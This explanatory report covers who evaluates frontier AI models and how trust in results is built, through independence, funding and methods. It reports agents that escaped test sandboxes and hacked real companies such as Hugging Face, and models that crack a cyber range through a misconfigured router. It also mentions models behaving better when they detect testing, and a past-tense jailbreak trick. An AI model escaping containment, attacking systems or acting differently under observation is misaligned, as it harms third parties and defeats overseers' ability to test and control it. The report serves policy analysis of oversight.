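# Who Evaluates AI Systems and How Trust in the Results Is Built

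## What AI evaluation is and who takes part in it

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work. Most public debate about it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models and test them before release. Since 2022, a growing number of outside organizations have also tested them, first nonprofit research groups, then government institutes, and more recently startups and consulting firms.

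Customers, regulators and insurers who read the results of an AI evaluation usually cannot repeat the tests themselves. Whether they should believe the results depends on who did the testing, who paid for it, what the testers had access to and how much they could publish.

### The basic terms

Researchers typically evaluate an AI system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analyzing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. They may test its capabilities (can it break into a computer?), its behavior (does it lie about having finished a task?) or its safeguards (does it refuse to help with a bioweapon?). One common capability test, "capture the flag", comes from computer security training. The tester hides secret information on a machine in a network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. If the model is good at hacking,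 the developer may train it to decline such work for the general public, or hold back the release.

A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and fixed scoring, which lets anyone compare one model with another. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the company Scale AI wrote with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, but their scores are easy to misread. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that models can often use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly, and that scores rise without a matching gain in ability when the questions have leaked into the training data.

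In red teaming, people look for inputs that make a system misbehave, trying whatever occurs to them instead of following a fixed task list. Researchers have found, for instance, that rewording a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training. The results depend heavily on the team's skill, so a team that finds no problems may simply lack skill.

An audit is wider than any of these. The auditor starts from something the developer has claimed or promised, or from a written standard, and checks the company's records, practices and systems against it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, did something close to this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of four grades of assurance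 that they propose. They also concede that auditing in the full sense they have in mind did not yet exist at the end of 2025. (Their vocabulary differs a little from the common one: they let "evaluation" cover the study of a whole company, and use "verification" for the checking of a single claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model.)

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim by people who cannot check it themselves. For example, an insurer deciding whether to cover a hospital's use of a chatbot cannot inspect the underlying model. The insurer has assurance if a competent auditor has inspected the model and the insurer can reasonably set a premium based on the auditor's report.

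A good test score can give a buyer very little reason to trust a model. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they still scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

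The tester's relationship to the developer also matters. A developer that tests its own model carries out a first-party check. A bank that tries out a model before buying it carries out a second-party check. The bank has no reason to make the product look good, but it tests for its own purposes and doesn't have to share the result with anyone else. A third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor its customer, but it can still have an interest in the result. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's models, which made each of them formally a third party and also a direct competitor of the company it was testing.

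### Who does the work

Developers still do much of the testing. They publish some of the results in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards often leave out the methods and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators who took part.

Government testing institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI, sometimes before release and with the developer's cooperation. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff work away from the conflicts of interest that, according to Time's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they would face in industry.

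Private evaluators include nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They also include businesses such as Irregular, which tests AI systems' hacking ability, and Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for particular industries. The consulting firm Accenture entered the field in 2026 through its AI business, Faculty. University researchers do similar work without belonging to an evaluation organization.

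Standards bodies and consortia write the methods that the other groups use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government standards body. The Frontier Model Forum, which developers set up, has issued initial best practices. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for independent testing. The government institutes have their own consortium, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

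One project can involve several of these groups. In early 2025, the American institute agreed to develop new tests with Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the company would run the tests, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the government.

People in the field call such arrangements "multistakeholder", meaning that several kinds of actor, often including academics, insurers and civil society groups, write the methods or review the findings together so that none decides alone. For the *International AI Safety Report*, for example, more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of the advisory panel, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed drafts, but the writers kept full discretion over the text. The participants do not need to have equal power. Developers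 own the models and can refuse access to them, which is why Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power."

### Why outsiders test at all

Developers know their own systems best, which is a good reason for them to do the testing, but the usual objection is that they have an interest in the result. A company that stands to earn money from a model also decides whether the model is safe enough to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. Competition makes the pressure worse, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

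Independent inspection has precedents in other industries. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a steam boiler that exploded at a German brewery in 1865, with a fault that a qualified technician could have spotted. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of what can happen without independent inspection, arguing that excessive self-certification let commercial pressure override safety.

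Outsiders also cannot see most of the evidence. Developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, problems during development and the results of internal tests. They also have in-house models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Outsiders cannot get around this secrecy by rebuilding a leading model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers can't reasonably be required to publish all the evidence about their AI systems, because some of it is legitimately confidential. A full account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would help someone make one, and a detailed description of the safeguards would help someone break them. Publishing trade secrets or customers' data would also do harm, though less. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose the arrangement that companies already have with financial auditors,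 in which a few qualified outsiders see the private material under strict terms and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on.

Outside testers are useful even when a developer is entirely candid, because they bring specialist knowledge and a fresh perspective. There is some evidence that this helps. The British and American institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed.

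Even an honest, independent evaluator will get uninformative results from a poor test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Mallen still thinks the findings can be meaningful, and cites what he regards as strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

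There is also a political objection. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for independent testing before release. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that analysts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to be setting the terms of their own oversight. This is a good reason to scrutinize who writes the rules for outside testing, but a weaker reason to do without it.

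### Independence, capacity and shared methods

Three institutional problems make outside tests of AI systems harder to trust. The first is a lack of independence. Evaluators need the developer's goodwill to get access, and some need its money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavorable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Refusing fees only partly solves this. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

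The second problem is limited capacity. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for government licensing of evaluators, estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organizations. METR, among the most prominent, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Funding has started to increase. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Skilled people are harder to find, and many of them learned their skills at the companies they would be testing, so hiring them makes an evaluator's independence harder to defend. Evaluators also have little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

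Safety staff seem to be scarce inside the companies as well. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate of 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at four leading developers. The analysts based the estimate on LinkedIn profiles and other public information. Three of the companies said the figure was too low but did not provide their own.

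The third problem is the lack of shared methods. Most evaluations of frontier models are done under one-off, confidential contracts, and evaluators told NPR that no common standard governs how they work with developers or what goes into a report. Two teams can test the same model with different tools and amounts of time, and get results that can't be compared. A developer with a choice of evaluators can then pick the one whose methods suit it.

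### From 2022 to autumn 2026

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, in part because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. That year she founded ARC Evals inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and it became the separate organization METR in December 2023, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.

Governments became involved in AI evaluation at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there, including the United States and China, declared that developers of the most powerful systems have a responsibility to ensure those systems are safe, including by testing them. Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes that month. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include pledges to support outside red teaming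 and third-party evaluation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes issued its mission statement in November 2024.

In 2025 the UK and US institutes and the international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February and put more weight on national security and crime. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June and emphasized standards, innovation and national security. The network took its present name in December.

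In the summer of 2026, developers began to disclose that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked real computer systems during testing. The dates come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
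| July 30 | Anthropic | Models broke into three organizations during capture-the-flag tests; the company found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs |
| August 5 | Meta | A model reached the internet through a misconfigured test and hacked another company |
| September 18 | Google | A Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May |

Outside evaluators were involved in several of these events. Irregular was running the tests in the Meta and Google cases. In July, agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of UK AISI's 122 test runs, according to Sharma's *From chatbots to hackers* (2026). On August 26, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research published an outside review of the Hugging Face breach, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

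Within a day of OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent safety testing, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). In mid-September Anthropic announced that it would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. OpenAI delayed the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 over safety concerns, and a day later six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor the testing of its own models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

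## Choosing who should run which tests

Evaluating an AI system involves writing the test, running it and interpreting the results. One organization can do all three, but it often makes sense to split them up. For example, a government may want to interpret the results itself but have a university write the questions.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin School report by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, sets out how to divide the work. It concentrates on who should write a test, but much of its reasoning also applies to who should run it. For example, if a test depends on getting the best performance out of one particular model, writing the test can require as much access to that model as running the test does.

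### Criteria for assigning a test

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest asking who could do the work at all, and then which of those candidates should do it.

Whether a candidate can run a test depends on its knowledge, access and money. Someone writing a test about viruses needs to know virology, and may also need skill at getting a model to show everything it can do. Some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks draw on classified information, the most sensitive of which can't leave government. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating this obstacle, because a lot of biological testing covers unclassified topics, such as how well a model troubleshoots laboratory methods. The access evaluators need also varies. If a developer plans to let anyone download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), evaluators need to be able to retrain the model,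 because people who want to misuse it will be able to.

The choice among capable candidates depends on speed and independence. Speed matters most when serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists. Independence matters more as the possible harm grows, especially if it would affect people outside the company. A candidate with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could quickly spot a faulty test, which is easier when the test follows an existing standard and is well documented.

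These criteria can conflict, and Thurnherr and colleagues don't claim to have an algorithm for weighing them. When the possible harm is very large, independence seems the hardest to give up, because an independent evaluator can hire experts, but a reader can't easily correct a result that the tester had a reason to distort.

The same report compares four ways of getting a test written:

| Who writes the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
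|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Good security, independence from developers, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to help outside evaluators develop |
| A government institute together with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, with the institute still able to oversee the work and use classified information | Expensive, and takes time to coordinate |
| Third parties with grants | Several teams can experiment and replicate each other's work | Quality is harder to control, and the writers are less accountable to the public |
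| The developer | Deep expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest and little outside oversight |

### What developers test themselves

Developers can test a model before anyone else can. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a two-stage process that the Forum's members typically follow. An internal team first checks whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, and the team then tests whether they reduce the risk enough for the company to continue training or release the model.

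In 2026, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended, before its own staff could use GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's safety report. It also used automated red teaming to search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful for comparing the two models, but it is weak evidence of how either would hold up against attacks outside that set.

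OpenAI also tests models against a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. An outsider has more reason to believe a developer that finds its own model dangerous than one that finds it safe, because a developer that finds danger has to take extra precautions and possibly delay release. But the developer may also benefit when customers hear how capable its new model is.

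Developers bring in outsiders for several purposes, and a phrase like "externally tested" can hide the differences. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of external assessment:

- In an independent evaluation, outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these included METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete and a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio. Teams working on biology and hacking tried versions of the model with and without safeguards.
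- In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's own work. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few organizations outside the big developers have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to critique its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.
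- In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field. Biologists devised scenarios for GPT-5 and rated how much its answers would help a novice, using a version that would answer any request.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside work by purpose: confirming the developer's results, testing its claims with different methods, or supplying expertise and staff that the company lacks. Only testing with different methods is likely to reveal a risk that the developer never thought to look for. Customers shouldn't count the work of an expert who fills a gap in the internal team as an independent check, even if it is excellent. The Forum describes third-party assessment as a complement to internal testing and lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Since developers set up the Forum, its account is good evidence of what they do but weaker evidence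 of what they should do.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results in August. A rival has skills and equipment that many outside evaluators lack, and it has no reason to favor the model. But it would gain from making the model look bad, and two companies that test each other may both go easy for fear of retaliation. Cross-testing is therefore a good way to find problems that a developer's own tests miss, but a customer shouldn't treat a clean result as proof that a model is safe.

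### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is a research organization inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that studies the risks of advanced AI and informs the government about them. It has no regulatory powers and relies on developers to give it models voluntarily. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff, many of them from industry, and funding of £66 million a year. DSIT had planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

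UK AISI works with OpenAI and Anthropic, expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and added one with Microsoft in May 2026. Its recent tests go beyond question-and-answer benchmarks. In September 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

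Its most striking result came on December 1, 2026. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether AI can hack into well-defended systems. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Designers of earlier networks of this kind, called cyber ranges, had planted a route for an attacker to find, but Zero Energy had no such route. The models started on a separate machine without login details. They were told to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network, and were given no hints.

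OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

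The institute could measure this because it tested versions of the models without their cyber safeguards. The public versions would have refused much of the work, so testing them would mostly have measured refusals. Safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model, so a government needs to know what the model could do without safeguards. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that OpenAI judged both models to have met its Critical threshold for hacking, and that the institute found its result supported that assessment.

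UK AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs therefore show what the models can do once an attacker has a foothold, but not whether they could gain one themselves. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute plans to test one starting point outside the network and one inside in the next version.

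Other features of the setup made the attack easier than it might be in practice. The network had automated defenses but no people responding to the intrusion, and the designers had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks, many of which are less secure than the simulated one.

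### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of NIST, within the US Commerce Department. By late October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its June 2025 mandate, as described in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, covers voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and assessments of foreign AI systems.

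The center has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies taking part.

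The center does this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its staff at less than a third of UK AISI's. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

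CAISI has also lost much of its public role. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The next director left within months, and in November the center still had no permanent head. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cites people familiar with the matter who said that administration officials told the center in June to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented a new executive order. The officials also had it take down the announcement of its May agreements. More recently, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the center more prominence and money, while critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings.

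The center still makes some of its work public. It assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI, which posted the assessment on its website in July. In November the center asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much a model improves what its users can do. But someone who wants to know how a new American model did in government tests can learn more from the British institute. Transformer also found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention.

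### Private evaluators, universities and Scale AI

Private evaluators often concentrate on one kind of risk. Irregular, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on one set of tasks involving real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. These scores are lower than the perfect record on Zero Energy, but the tasks were different. Two evaluators found a sharp improvement using different tests, which is better evidence than either result alone.

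University researchers are well placed to work on testing methods because they don't depend on developers for business and can criticize anyone's tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the agent made the right booking, so they miss serious mistakes it made along the way. Finding this kind of flaw takes time and expertise, but not early access to models, which academics rarely get.

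In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose a private company, Scale AI, as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI argued that without outside evaluators, governments would have to build their own testing facilities, which would be expensive and probably still couldn't meet demand.

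Four months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14 billion, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). The government had chosen Scale as an independent evaluator, but Scale's largest known investor was now an AI developer. The partnership continued anyway, as did Scale's other government business, including a $500 million defense contract reported in Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

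The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out in October 2026, 20 months after the announcement. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

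The division of labor was sensible. The government chose chemistry as the subject, Scale's experts wrote the questions with CAISI, and Scale says the government should analyze the results and make the policy decisions. Meta's stake in Scale is harder to defend. Meta's rivals, and anyone comparing Meta's models with theirs, would have good reason to ask for a second evaluator.

### Three assignments worked through

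Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. This is best treated as two tests. The first checks whether the model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon once its safeguards are removed. The testers need deep access to the model and may need classified information to judge its answers, and a leak of the test itself could be dangerous. Thurnherr and colleagues assign this test to a government institute working in-house, and it is hard to see who else could do it.

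The other test measures whether the model makes a novice more capable using information that is already public. The usual method is an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. It takes biological expertise but no security clearance, and little special access unless the developer will release the weights. A model might help in many ways, so it's useful to have several teams looking for them. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies fund a number of third parties, and perhaps also require developers to produce tests that others can verify. A nonprofit such as SecureBio would be a natural candidate for a grant. The developer's own expert probing can add evidence, but it shouldn't be the only study.

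A coding benchmark is much easier to assign. It involves no state secrets, a wrong score is unlikely to lead to deaths, and a computer can check much of the work by running the code. The main danger is that the questions were in the models' training data. A university group or a private benchmark company could write the tasks and keep some of them secret. Developers could run the public part themselves, while the benchmark's owner runs the secret part and publishes both scores. It would be better if the owner didn't sell training data to the developers it ranks. A standards body could also do this job. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 NIST launched a platform that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere.

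Bad medical advice from an AI model puts the public at risk, and testing for it requires doctors and realistic patients. Government AI institutes are independent but mostly work on national security. A developer can hire doctors but has an interest in the result. The best choice is probably a university hospital or an independent medical nonprofit, paid by a health regulator or a group of hospitals. The test should include conversations with ordinary users as well as exam questions, because a model can score well on benchmarks and still give unsafe advice.

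In December 2026 ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that has tested medical equipment for more than 60 years, announced a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. ECRI will analyze 12 months of data on how AI-enabled devices perform in hospitals, test some of the devices in its laboratory and publish its reports. The contract doesn't cover general chatbots, but the same arrangement could work for them, with a regulator paying, specialists testing and hospitals supplying evidence from actual use.

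### Government-led testing or a private market

The case for putting governments in charge is strongest for the most dangerous capabilities. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research on nine auditing regimes in other industries, where public bodies, or private ones they appointed, tended to be more involved when the risks were high and the information sensitive. A government institute can combine classified knowledge with access to unprotected models, and it doesn't depend on developers' fees. It can also act on what it finds, as when the NCSC published advice for British organizations alongside the Zero Energy results.

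Supporters of a private market point to the limits of public bodies. Governments struggle to hire people who could earn far more at an AI company, a problem that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress CAISI faces. They also tend to be cautious with public money, which makes them slow to try new methods. Thurnherr and colleagues want more competing evaluators, partly to improve quality and partly so that a government institute doesn't become a "single point of failure" if it loses its funding.

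CAISI kept its budget and continued testing in 2026, but the White House could still stop it from publishing assessments, so funding isn't the only weak point. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't released it by September. Secret test results may help officials make decisions, but customers and insurers can't rely on them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, adds that treating AI safety as a national security matter crowds out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

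In a private market, developers are the evaluators' main customers, so more competition may make evaluators less independent if they compete to be easy to work with. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore suggest that public bodies negotiate access on the evaluators' behalf, so that evaluators depend less on developers. They also suggest that governments pay some of the early costs of entering the field and shift over time toward overseeing private evaluators.

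This is a reasonable plan for most tests, but it requires a public body with enough skill to tell good work from bad and enough independence to object. UK AISI probably qualifies, but CAISI currently has only the skill. An American developer that wants outsiders to trust its results on the most dangerous capabilities would do well to give the same model to UK AISI and at least one private evaluator that is free to publish.

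## Funding evaluators and protecting their independence

An evaluator with the right to publish whatever it finds may still be reluctant to upset the developer. That reluctance can affect its many judgment calls, such as how long to keep looking for a problem and how strongly to word a warning. If the evaluator resolves most of the doubtful calls in the developer's favor, the report as a whole may be too positive even if every sentence in it is true.

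### How an honest evaluator becomes lenient

The most obvious pressure on an evaluator's independence is payment by the company it tests. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year from one developer, and its chance of losing that client is 10% after a favorable report and 50% after a critical one. A critical report then raises the risk of losing the client by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of $1.6 million a year in revenue.

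A lenient report can also be costly if somebody exposes it. Suppose exposure would cost the same evaluator $10 million a year in business from other clients. Leniency then stops paying once the chance of exposure is above 16%, because 16% of $10 million is $1.6 million. In a confidential test that nobody else can repeat, the real chance may be much lower. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it would help to make a critical report less costly to the evaluator or a lenient one more likely to be exposed.

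Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing that found such incentives systematically bias auditors toward findings that managers like. Their example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

The pressure is stronger when the client can shop around for an evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluation today with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors ended up relying on ratings that hid the risk of subprime mortgages.

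An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer for access. METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews and tests of Anthropic's models, reports and internal systems between October 2025 and November 2026. An evaluator that does this much work with one company has a lot to lose if the company ends its access. There is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The two organizations kept working together. But a company can fix vulnerabilities, and would probably find it harder to accept a report concluding that it shouldn't release its next model.

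Individual staff can have conflicts of interest that don't appear in the evaluator's accounts. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who come from AI developers usually can't sell their shares in the company for some time. If a tester holds $500,000 of a developer's stock and a bad report lowers the share price by 10%, the tester loses $50,000. That is a lot compared with most salaries, even though it is little compared with a large evaluation contract.

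The prospect of a job with a developer can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company he is testing. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. The story is satire, but the job offer is realistic because developers pay well for evaluators' skills. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing.

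A strict rule on past employment would exclude some of the people who best understand how developers work. Miles Brundage, for example, led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. It seems more reasonable to bar former employees for a few years from evaluating their old company than to keep them out of the field.

### The Gujarat experiment

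Economists have tested some of these remedies in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories with the state's pollution regulator. They picked about half of the factories at random and changed the rules for them:

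- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technicians revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

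Auditors under the old rules often reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. Factories under the new rules responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions.

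Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. The improvement therefore came at least partly from changing auditors' incentives, not just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

This is the best available evidence that the payment problem can be fixed, and the reasoning also applies to AI. In the example above, random assignment and central payment would remove most of the $1.6 million cost of a critical report, because the developer could no longer respond by hiring a different evaluator. Back-checks would raise the chance of exposing a lenient report. But the experiment tested these changes as a package, so it doesn't show which of them a developer or regulator could safely leave out.

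Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and only a few evaluators can run some of the most difficult tests, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do roughly the same job. If just two evaluators are qualified to test for biological risks, random assignment will send each of them to any given developer about half the time, so both will still want to stay on good terms with it. Assignment would also have to account for skills, since a team that specializes in hacking may be unable to test medical advice.

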